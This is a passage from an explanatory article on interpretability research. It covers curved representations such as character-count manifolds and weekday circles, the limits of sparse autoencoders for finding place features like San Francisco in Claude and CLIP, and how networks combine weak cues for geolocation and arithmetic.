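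The study depended on knowing what to measure. Gurnee and colleagues could sort the activations by character count because a program can calculate it for any text. They warn that the approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts without an obvious scale. The same method could apply to places, since GPS coordinates would give each photo a known location.

### Attempts to reproduce the curve in open models

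Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers have looked for the curve in open models. The broadest attempt is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and fitted linear probes at every layer. The table gives the share of required line breaks that each model predicted, the layer with the best probe, that probe's R² and the share of variance in the first three components. The error in characters is calculated from R², assuming counts are spread evenly over the line.

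| Model | Breaks predicted | Best layer | R² | Error | First three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 16 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 17 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 5 | 0.791 | 20 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 23 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (all sizes) | 18 | 0.491 | 31 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.363 | 35 | 78.8% |

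The stronger models arrange the counts in order along a smooth curve. But the best layer was never one of the first two, where Claude's count is already precise, and three components captured most of the variance, compared with six in Claude. An earlier attempt on Llama-3.1-8B, HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), also reported a result contrary to Anthropic's.

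The different setups could explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic varied the line width, while T-Tech used only one. When every line has 150 characters, the count and the number of remaining characters add up to about 150, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. A peak in a later layer could reflect the comparison with the line's end instead of the count. T-Tech also ran no interventions, so its results show where the count is readable but not whether the models use it there.

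Gemma-3 models predict about two thirds to three quarters of the required line breaks, yet the best linear probe for the character count in the 4B version is off by about 31 characters, or several words. The line-break score doesn't penalize breaks in the wrong places, so the model's count may be less exact than the score suggests. Still, the probe probably misses much of the model's information about its position in the line.

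### Do curves refute the linear representation hypothesis?

Engels and colleagues first titled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They later added "One-Dimensionally" before "Linear", which reflects a dispute over what the linear representation hypothesis claims. Chris Olah, a co-author of the toy-model paper that helped popularize the hypothesis, admitted in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that its wording had conflated two claims. One is that every concept has a single direction. The other is that representations are linear in the mathematical sense. In that sense, the activation for two concepts is the sum of their contributions, and scaling a contribution makes the concept stronger or weaker without changing what it is.

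Olah considers the second claim the important one, and a circle of weekdays can satisfy it. The circle lies in a plane, the plane's contribution adds to those of other concepts, and points along a line from the center through Tuesday represent Tuesday at different strengths. Someone interested only in Tuesday can still read it from a direction. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, but they reject the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

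Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that curved concepts fall outside the hypothesis because it is about directions, while on a curve the distances between points also carry meaning. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving an activation from the center of "Wednesday" toward that of "Thursday" changed the model's answers smoothly. A list of seven separate weekday directions would leave out the order of the days and everything between them. Bhalla and colleagues still assume that the contributions of different curves add together, so they keep much of what Olah considers essential. They also caution that the term "manifold" is partly a convention, since nobody has established that these shapes meet the mathematical definition.

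The two sides agree on most of the observations. The circles and the helix refute the claim that one direction per concept is always enough, at least when "weekday" counts as a single concept, but not the claim that contributions add up. As in the compass example, a probe for one place could still succeed on a curved surface, but it wouldn't capture the relations between places, and with many places its margin could be very small.

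### A code that depends on magnitude

A stronger counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single list of numbers at each step. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained such networks to read up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. The smallest networks represent a symbol with the same direction wherever it occurs in the sequence, and encode its position in the magnitude.

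Csordás and colleagues describe an onion representation, so called because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. For example, a network could represent two symbols as A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and store a sequence by multiplying the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01, then adding the results. The sequence A, B, A becomes (1.01, 0.1). The first number is larger, so the first symbol is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the second symbol is B, and subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the third is A. No weighted sum with a threshold can read the third symbol, because it alternates between B and A as the first number rises from 0 to 1.11 over the eight possible sequences.

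To find out which code the networks use, the researchers tried three ways of changing chosen symbols in the stored sequence. The first replaced a separate subspace for each position, the second did the same for each pair of neighboring symbols, and the third swapped symbols at the magnitude belonging to their position. The table shows how often the networks then produced the intended sequence.

| Numbers in the network's memory | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
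|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeat at least 95% of sequences perfectly, but the subspace methods almost never work on them. These networks may be too small for separate subspaces, since giving each of 30 symbols its own direction in each of nine positions would require 270 directions, while the onion needs only 30. The largest networks have room for separate subspaces and use them. The magnitude method works on those networks too, so a successful intervention doesn't prove that a network uses the code the intervention assumes.

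Unlike the weekday circle, this code breaks the scaling rule in Anthropic's definition, because making a symbol's contribution ten times smaller moves the symbol to another position in the sequence instead of weakening it. In the 64-number networks, a linear probe and a standard nonlinear probe both failed to recover the stored sequence, while a probe that removed one symbol at a time was 98% accurate.

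Nobody knows how common such codes are. These networks are tiny, the task is artificial, and the code suits only sequences that the network reads back in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar but did not test this. CLIP's final step rescales every embedding to length 1, which largely rules out the simplest version of such a code. The rescaling removes the overall magnitude but preserves the relative sizes of different contributions.

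### Why these shapes arise

Modell and colleagues start from the idea that a concept is a set of values with distances between them, such as dates around the year. They assume that each value has its own direction and that the cosine similarity between two nearby values falls with the square of their distance d, as in cos ≈ 1 − c·d² for some constant c. The squared distance between two arrows of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos, so the distance between the representations is approximately

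√(2 − 2(1 − c·d²)) = √(2c) · d

Short steps along the curve are therefore proportional to short steps in the concept. The length of any path is the sum of such steps, so it is proportional too. Straight-line distance may not be, because a curve can bend back toward itself.

They tested this by estimating path lengths between neighboring points. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, path length and time of year had a correlation of 0.97. In GPT-2, the years 1900 to 1999 were in nearly perfect order, but later years were further apart than early ones. The correlation reached 0.99 when the researchers used the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 appeared. They chose that scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the result is weaker evidence for the theory. If places follow the same pattern, distances on a network's map may not match distances in kilometers, and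 heavily photographed districts might take up more room than their area suggests.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the shapes to the training text. Suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. They prove that word embeddings, simple models that learn from which words occur near each other, then represent the months by sines and cosines of the time of year. The slowest wave has the largest amplitude and draws the circle, and faster waves add the ripples. When co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the amplitude of the nth wave is

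a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ sets how quickly it falls off. For σ = 1, the tenth wave has about a tenth of the first one's amplitude and therefore about 1% of its variance. Fine distinctions depend on these fast waves, yet a plot of the largest components leaves them out. Olah had warned in 2024 that what looks like noise around a clean curve may be essential to its geometry.

The months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from their Wikipedia statistics. The months' links to other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "hurricane", are enough to restore the order. A model based only on the distances between the 48 contiguous US states predicted patterns similar to those in word embeddings and in a language model, where the states form a curved sheet. Weighted sums can recover coordinates from such a sheet, which is consistent with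 the linear maps that Gurnee and Tegmark found. However, the theory guarantees only that accuracy improves slowly as components are added. On a two-dimensional map, halving the typical error can take up to 16 times as many components.

The proofs cover word embeddings but not CLIP's image encoder, which learns from pixels as well as captions. The match with large language models is empirical. The theory also makes shape alone weaker evidence. In T-Tech's strongest models, the counts complete one turn in about 155 positions, roughly the length of a line. A smooth sequence of 150 positions can produce a slow wave of that length even if the model has no circular counter.

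A theory of how a shape arises doesn't explain how the model uses it either. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Sheridan Feucht and others whose title states that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. If so, a model may answer a question about months partly by adding ordinary numbers, even though its activations for the months form a circle.

### No curved map of a city yet

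No published work appears to show a curved map at the scale of neighborhoods in a network that infers places from photos or ordinary text. The 48 states are much larger than neighborhoods, and many finer results come from systems that receive the location as input. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025), for instance, studies encoders that turn coordinates into embeddings, so a map inside one is not evidence that CLIP builds a map from pictures of streets.

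*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports the closest result, which is linear. A weighted sum of a transformer's features predicted the coordinates of Manhattan intersections with an R² of 0.988, tested on intersections not used in the fitting. If the intersections' north-south positions have a standard deviation of 5 km, the typical error is about 550 m, small enough to distinguish many neighborhoods. An untrained network of the same design reached 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, so training accounts for much of the accuracy but not all. The study does not show that the model uses this map, and a good linear readout doesn't show whether the map is flat or curved, as Claude's representation of character count demonstrates.

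To look for a curved map in CLIP, an investigator could average the activations of many photos from each block of San Francisco, so that differences in weather, cars and camera angle largely cancel out. If CLIP has such a map, the averages should lie near a low-dimensional surface, with neighboring blocks close together. Photos from other streets would also have to land in the right places on that surface. Moving a photo's activation along the surface from Twin Peaks toward the Castro should make CLIP prefer the captions of the neighborhoods in between, in order.

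## Searching with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can be trained without labels or a prior guess about what the network represents. Averaging activations block by block requires photos with coordinates and a suspicion that the network contains a map, while a probe requires labels for the property it predicts. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from a large collection of activations and rebuilds each activation from a few dictionary entries, called features. The investigator can then read through the features or check which ones become active on photos of San Francisco.

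### Learning a dictionary of directions

The autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here x is the activation, w_i is a list of weights and b_i is an offset. Because of the ReLU, a feature is either off or positive. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each strength by the feature's direction d_i and adds up the results, plus a fixed offset, to get a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to minimize the average of

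‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i(x) · ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this loss on Claude 3 Sonnet. They included the length ‖d_i‖ because without it, training could shrink the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long, leaving the reconstruction unchanged.

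The two-neuron layer from the beginning shows how the penalty favors concepts. San Francisco adds (1, 1) to the activation, and night adds (1, −1). Suppose one dictionary has a direction of length 1 for each concept, and another has the neuron directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The second dictionary needs (0, −1) because strengths can't be negative. Both reconstruct every photo's activation exactly, so they differ only in the penalty, which the table gives in multiples of λ.

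| Photo | Concept directions | Neuron directions |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, day | 1.41 | 2 |
| Elsewhere, night | 1.41 | 2 |
| San Francisco, night | 2.83 | 2 |

The concept directions have the lower average penalty if fewer than 41% of the photos that show at least one of the two concepts show both. The method therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

The penalty also hides weak concepts. If a concept adds a strength a along a direction perpendicular to the other active features, its feature's best value f minimizes (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. A feature therefore stays off if its concept's strength is always below λ/2, even if the concept is reliably present. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* proposes a common alternative, the k-sparse autoencoder, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features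 for each activation. A weak concept can still disappear if k others are stronger.

### San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on activations from halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. Many features were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Features | Dead | Live features | San Francisco features |
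|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 11 |

The dictionaries contained features for countries, cities, neighborhoods and single buildings. The best known responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its maximum strength, the model's answers described the model as the Golden Gate Bridge. Features with similar directions represented Alcatraz and the Presidio, and somewhat less similar ones represented Lake Tahoe and Yosemite.

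A search of single neurons would have missed most such features. For 82% of the features in a random sample from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. This is the best evidence that the lack of a San Francisco neuron gives little reason to think a network lacks a San Francisco direction, although it comes from a language model, not CLIP.

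The single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest, each more specific than the original. This is probably because a dictionary with room to spare can lower its loss by adding entries for common combinations. In the table of penalties, a photo of San Francisco at night has a penalty of 2.83 with two features but only 2 with a feature of its own. The number of San Francisco features depends on the size of the dictionary, and there is no reason to take one, two or eleven as the number the model itself uses. Patrick Leask and colleagues stated the general point in the title of a 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

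Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt, took the five most active features on its last token and had Claude write an explanation of each. A person then judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept. This method would miss a borough feature that ranked sixth or that Claude explained badly, so the true coverage may be somewhat higher. The researchers took the gap as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found.

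A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, distinguishes how often a feature's label fits when the feature is active from how likely the dictionary is to contain a feature for a concept that matters. Anthropic measured the first and found it to be high for strong activations. Someone searching for San Francisco needs to know the second, and the borough result is one of the few direct measurements of it.

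### How common a place has to be

Templeton and colleagues then looked at which concepts get a feature. They took 100 to 200 chemical elements, and as many cities, animals and foods, and counted how often each name occurs in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Common names almost always had a feature and rare ones seldom did. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of a feature when its frequency was slightly below

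1 / (number of live features)

For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A feature for a place mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live features, 85 times as many as the largest one had. If 65% of the features were dead, as in the largest dictionary, it would need almost three billion in total. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* guesses that the model's activations have about 8,200 dimensions. Each feature has an encoder weight and a decoder weight per dimension, so a billion features would take about 16 trillion weights. If a concept has to appear a fixed number of times in the training data before the dictionary can learn it, the amount of data would also have to grow in proportion to the number of features.

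The loss function makes such a rule plausible. Suppose a place comes up once in a million tokens and accounts for a tenth of the activation's variance (more precisely, its average squared length) when it does. Leaving it out of the dictionary raises the unexplained share of the variance by only 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.00001 percentage points. Describing something common a little better reduces the loss far more than including the place would.

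The rule is an empirical pattern in one model, and the researchers tested it on concepts with one-word names. They counted names by searching for the word, so the count for the metal lead included every other use of "lead", and a count for Twin Peaks would include the television series. The dictionaries' training data also closely resembled the model's own, so the results don't show whether a rare place lacks a feature because it seldom appeared in the dictionary's training data or because the model never learned it well.

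A place without its own feature can still be represented in the reconstruction by a combination of features. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together be enough to specify New York City. San Francisco could be represented in the same way. To check, an investigator can train a probe on the activations of all the features and see whether it recognizes San Francisco. If it does, the dictionary holds the information even though no single feature stands for the city.

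### Features with holes in them

A San Francisco feature can also fail to respond to some photos of San Francisco. Suppose the city adds a direction c of length 1 to the activation, and the Golden Gate Bridge adds a perpendicular direction b of length 1. Every photo of the bridge is also a photo of the city, so its activation is c + b. Separate features for c and b would reconstruct it with a total strength of 2. A bridge feature that points along c + b can reconstruct it equally well alone, with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. This lowers the penalty, and the city feature can stay off.

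In what researchers call feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a San Francisco feature might respond to every photo of the city except those that show the Golden Gate Bridge, because a bridge feature responds to those instead. An investigator who looked only at the images that activate the city feature most strongly would find nothing wrong with it, because all of them would show San Francisco. But removing it wouldn't stop the network from recognizing the city in photos of the bridge.

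*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) lists absorption among several known defects of the method. Developers have responded with new designs, such as the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested dictionaries of different sizes together. The smallest dictionary has to describe the data with general features before the larger ones add specific ones. Someone using an ordinary dictionary can work around absorption by collecting the San Francisco photos on which the city feature is inactive and checking which other features are active.

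### When the concept is a curve

Each feature is a single direction, so a concept that lies on a curve needs several of them. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that an autoencoder trained on points from a circle can keep lowering its loss slightly by covering the circle with more features. The size of the gain is easy to calculate. Suppose N features point in evenly spaced directions and the autoencoder rebuilds each point exactly from the two nearest. On a circle of radius 1, the average penalty is then

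tan(π/N) / (π/N)

in multiples of λ. It is 1.27 for 4 features, 1.05 for 8 and 1.0003 for 100. Going from 4 to 8 features saves 17%, and going from 8 to 100 saves another 5%. The gain never quite runs out, so a large dictionary may spend many entries on one simple shape.

Bhalla and colleagues studied how autoencoders represent curved concepts and distinguished two outcomes, capture and tiling. In capture, the same small group of features rebuilds the curve at every point, and the group has no more features than the flat space containing the curve has dimensions. In tiling, each feature covers only part of the curve, much as each place cell in an animal's hippocampus fires in one part of its surroundings. Tiling comes in two forms. The curve is shattered when the parts hardly overlap, so that activity passes from one feature to the next along the curve. It is diluted when several redundant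 features are active at every point and the set changes gradually.

Suppose CLIP had a curved map of San Francisco. Under capture, an investigator would find a few features whose strengths work like coordinates. Under shattering, they would find roughly one feature per neighborhood, which would be easy to label but would hide the map. Under dilution, they would find dozens of overlapping features, each responding to some patch of the city, with perhaps none matching a named neighborhood.

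Bhalla and colleagues prove that k features capture a curve lying in k dimensions if they span exactly those dimensions, the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error is small. The cosine limit is 1/3 for a circle, but only 1/11 for a curve that takes six dimensions, like the one for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Large dictionaries are unlikely to meet this limit, since splitting produces features with similar directions. The proof also assumes an ideal encoder that searches for the best features, whereas a real one computes its features in a single pass.

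#### Forty-eight known shapes

The theory was tested on artificial activations built from known shapes. There were eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, with six versions of each. The 48 shapes were placed at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each sample was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise. The k-sparse autoencoders had 512 features and trained on two million samples, with the number of features active at once varied from 3 to 25.

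For each shape, they picked as many features as the shape has dimensions and measured how much of its variation those features could reconstruct. This score peaked at about four active features per sample. The autoencoder shared features between unrelated shapes when too few were active. When many were active, it assigned redundant features to each shape, and single features became less specific. The best number of active features therefore depends on how many shapes are present at once, which someone working on a real network doesn't know.

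#### Llama-3.1-8B

They then trained autoencoders of five designs on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens. They analyzed only the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance, and tested them on concepts such as temperature, color, weekday and year. As they allowed more features, the features reconstructed more of a concept's variation, and this leveled off only when there were many more features than dimensions in the concept's curve. On average, then, the autoencoders diluted the curves, spreading them across more features than they had dimensions.

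A little of the excess is unavoidable because feature activations can't be negative. For example, a circle centered on the origin lies in two dimensions, but reconstructing it takes at least three feature directions. In general, this constraint adds only one feature to the minimum, so it can't explain a feature count far above the number of dimensions.

The features for years illustrate dilution. Some responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Neither kind represents a particular year, and an investigator who examined them one at a time might describe one as "years ending in 7" without noticing that it belongs to a larger structure. Strengthening one such feature can also push the activation off the curve instead of along it. Bhalla and colleagues give this as a reason why changing single features often has weak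 or erratic effects.

#### Putting the pieces back together

If a curve is in pieces, it may be possible to find the pieces by noting which features are active together. Simple counts of joint activity mislead in two ways. Features that are active almost everywhere coincide with everything, and two features can coincide because a third accompanies both. Bhalla and colleagues therefore borrowed the Ising model from physics. They set s_i to 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is off, and fitted

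p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number h_i accounts for how often feature i is active. The coupling J_ij is positive if i and j tend to be active together once the model has accounted for all the other features, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A standard algorithm then sorts the features into groups with strong couplings of either sign. Mostly positive couplings inside a group indicate capture, mostly negative ones indicate shattering, and a mixture indicates dilution.

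In the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes. They were cleanest when 8 to 16 features were active at once, and the shapes could be rebuilt from them. In Llama, the procedure recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias without labels. It also found a curve nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

This is encouraging for someone who doesn't know what to search for, but the check on real activations was small. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping features on just three concepts, with three features each, which they had selected with the help of labels. Couplings and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the concepts best. Similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had used to find their circles, did not separate them. The method also struggles most with dilution, the case found in Llama, because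 mixed positive and negative couplings leave the algorithm no clear groups. Features that respond to several concepts blur the groups further. Bhalla and colleagues call the procedure a workaround and think the real solution is a tool that searches for curved shapes from the start.

### A different dictionary each time

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, and a different start can produce different features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported this in a 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. A San Francisco feature could therefore appear in one run and be missing from the next, even though the network being studied hasn't changed.

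Bhalla and colleagues defend the method against part of this criticism. A curve can be divided into pieces in many equally good ways, so two dictionaries may have entirely different features and still describe the same curve. The team compared dictionaries of different designs and found little agreement between the directions of the features, and not much more between their strengths on random text. The agreement was strong on activations from a single curve.

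The defense works for curves, but it doesn't explain why a concept with a single direction would appear in some runs and not others. If an investigator trains five dictionaries on CLIP and only one has a San Francisco feature, the others may have divided a map differently or spread the city over general features, or the one feature may be an accident. A probe trained on each dictionary's feature activations would show whether all five contain the information about the city.

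### Comparison with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one. They first made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained autoencoders of four designs on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and sparsity, and counted a direction as recovered if a learned one matched it with a cosine above 0.8. When all the directions were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these designs found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, a k-sparse autoencoder called TopK, recovered 99.9% of them.

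They then made some directions much rarer than others, as happens with concepts in real data. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. This agrees with the frequency rule, and here the researchers knew that the missing directions existed.

The second test compared normally trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B with three restricted versions. One had decoder directions fixed at random values, another had a fixed random encoder, and in the third, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third version came close to normal training. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal training. A language model using a feature's label to predict which texts activate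 the feature was right 88% of the time, compared with 90% for normal training. The third version also matched or beat normal training at editing single facts, such as the country a city is in.

This comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because the third version could still learn a good deal. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction rotate by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any perpendicular target. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests. They explained only 58% and 60% of the variance, and on the editing test, the version with fixed random directions scored 0.57–0.62, while normal training scored 0.72–0.74.

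Korznikov and colleagues looked for the single feature that best identified a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, in dictionaries with learned directions and in dictionaries with fixed random ones. At one sparsity setting, the best feature was right 70% of the time in both, compared with 50% for guessing. A dictionary with 73,728 entries will contain some that match a concept by luck. Anyone who finds a feature that responds most strongly to San Francisco photos should therefore compare it with the best feature in a random dictionary of the same size.

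Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a judgment on the method itself. TopK's near-perfect score on the easier artificial data supports that reading, since it shows that a dictionary can find the true directions under favorable conditions. But the percentage of variance explained didn't show which design had found them.

### What the dictionary leaves over

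Sparse autoencoders never reconstruct real activations exactly. The three autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, which left up to 35% in the residual, the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The representation of a rarely mentioned place could lie entirely in the residual, as could that of a concept too weak to overcome the sparsity penalty.

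The residual matters most when researchers intervene on features. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, describe the usual procedure, in which researchers encode the activation, compute the residual, change the strength of a feature, decode the result and add the residual back. The last step keeps the network from failing merely because the reconstruction is imperfect, but it also restores everything the dictionary missed. If CLIP still recognizes San Francisco after researchers switch off every feature that seems related to it, the residual may contain the information CLIP is using.

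Leaving out the residual is a poor test because it damages all of the network's skills at once. Training one probe on the reconstruction and another on the residual, using the same photos, is more informative. If the residual probe recognizes San Francisco nearly as well as a probe trained on the full activation, the dictionary is the wrong place to look for the city, even if its features seem sensible.

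### Place features in CLIP and in location encoders

Stevens and colleagues applied the method to a version of CLIP, with a dictionary of 24,576 features trained on ImageNet photos. Some features responded to specific countries. One responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the sidewalk pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. Another responds to the Brandenburg Gate, the shirts of the German national team and Oktoberfest. They found nothing comparable in the image-only model DINOv2, where the closest match to the Brazil feature responded most strongly to lamps. They interpreted the country features only by looking at images. Their interventions concerned bird markings and parts of scenes, such as sand and grass.

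This dictionary was poorly suited to finding a feature for a city. If the frequency rule carries over to images, a concept would have to appear in roughly one image patch in 25,000 to have an even chance of getting a feature. ImageNet's makers chose photos of 1,000 kinds of object, so few are likely to show San Francisco streets, and even fewer to show any one neighborhood.

In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) examined three location encoders, networks that turn coordinates into embeddings. They describe regional features, such as one that responds to rainforest in the Amazon basin, another to Australian deserts and a third to archaeological sites in the Middle East. As with the coordinate encoders mentioned earlier, these features don't explain how a network recognizes a place in a photo. GeoCLIP is the closest of the three to CLIP because it was trained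 to match CLIP's image embeddings. Its dictionaries explained the least variance, 52% for locations spread evenly over land and 65% for places that people visit. Each dictionary also had only as many features as the embedding has dimensions, which leaves little room to separate concepts in superposition.

Results from language models are similar. De Sabbata and colleagues ran place names through Mistral-7B and found features for Wales, southern Italy and cities in general. Only 67 of the dictionary's 32,768 features had a clear geographic pattern, and most of the rest never became active on the names. The researchers call the results preliminary. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that 3–5% of the features in its dictionaries were spatially selective, including some for compass directions or ranges of coordinates. A higher share is expected because its dictionaries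 come from the layers where probes did best on spatial reasoning tasks.

A dictionary meant to find Twin Peaks in CLIP would need training photos in which Twin Peaks is common, such as several thousand street scenes from each San Francisco neighborhood. The frequency rule suggests that even a modest dictionary could then include features for neighborhoods. But choosing those photos requires deciding in advance what to look for, which removes much of the method's advantage over a probe.

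## Skills assembled from many parts of the network

Researchers use probes and dictionaries to look for something in the activations that represents San Francisco. But if a network identifies the city by adding up many weak clues from different layers, it may have no such representation until its last step.

### Ten weak cues

Suppose a photo is equally likely to come from any of 1,000 neighborhoods, so the odds that it came from Twin Peaks are 1 to 999. The photo shows ten cues, such as a steep street, a style of garage door and a type of street lamp, each three times as common in photos of Twin Peaks as in photos from elsewhere. If the cues are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 3, and all ten together multiply them by 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

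| Cues | Odds for Twin Peaks | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3 : 999 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 243 : 999 | 20% |
| 7 | 2,187 : 999 | 69% |
| 9 | 19,683 : 999 | 95% |
| 10 | 59,049 : 999 | 98% |

The probability of Twin Peaks is very low with a single cue but reaches 98% with all ten. Taking away any one of the ten lowers it only to 95%, so removing the cues one at a time would make each look unimportant, as it would with the units of a coarse code.

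Each cue adds ln 3 ≈ 1.1 to the log-odds, so the ten cues raise them from −6.9 to 4.1. A transformer's running total is well suited to this kind of sum. If five cues enter it in the first half of the network and five in the second, a probe halfway through could give Twin Peaks a probability of only 20%. A probe on the last layer would find a good direction for Twin Peaks, but that direction would hold only the finished sum.

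Real cues overlap, so together they provide less evidence than independent cues would. If the ten cues formed five pairs that always occur together, they would count as five, and the probability would reach only 20%. A worldwide search, with 74.5 million neighborhood-sized areas to choose from, would need 17 independent cues of this strength to make the right area more likely than not.

### Which objects geolocation models use

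Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, tested which parts of a photo an image geolocation model relies on. They trained an image network to tell whether a street photo came from France, India or Japan, and it was right for 87% of new photos. For each of 600 photos, they computed a heat map of the areas that most influenced the network's answer. They then used a second model to divide each photo into object-like segments, and cut out rectangles around the segments that best matched the heat map.

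Covering these rectangles lowered accuracy more than covering random ones of similar size. Showing the network only these rectangles also preserved more accuracy than showing it only random ones. The rectangles contained vehicles, walls, street signs and road markings, among other things. The evidence for a country therefore comes at least partly from several kinds of recognizable object.

The test doesn't show that the network needs to combine cues. Choosing among three equally common countries takes about 1.6 bits, which a single cue can supply if it takes a different value in each country. The researchers also didn't label the segments, so they can't say how much road markings matter compared with vehicles. Better evidence comes from the experiment described earlier, in which researchers erased revealing details from photos. GPT-5 mini kept almost two thirds of its score within 1 km, so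 it must often have had other clues to use.

### Arithmetic as a collection of partial rules

Arithmetic in language models is the best-studied skill of this kind. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four models short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different problem and measured how far the answer shifted. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons from layer 16 on compute the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

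Most of these neurons follow a crude rule. One in layer 24 activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when the two numbers are equal, or when the result leaves a certain remainder. Together, a few such rules can single out an answer. For example, 158 is the only number from 150 to 180 that ends in 8 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

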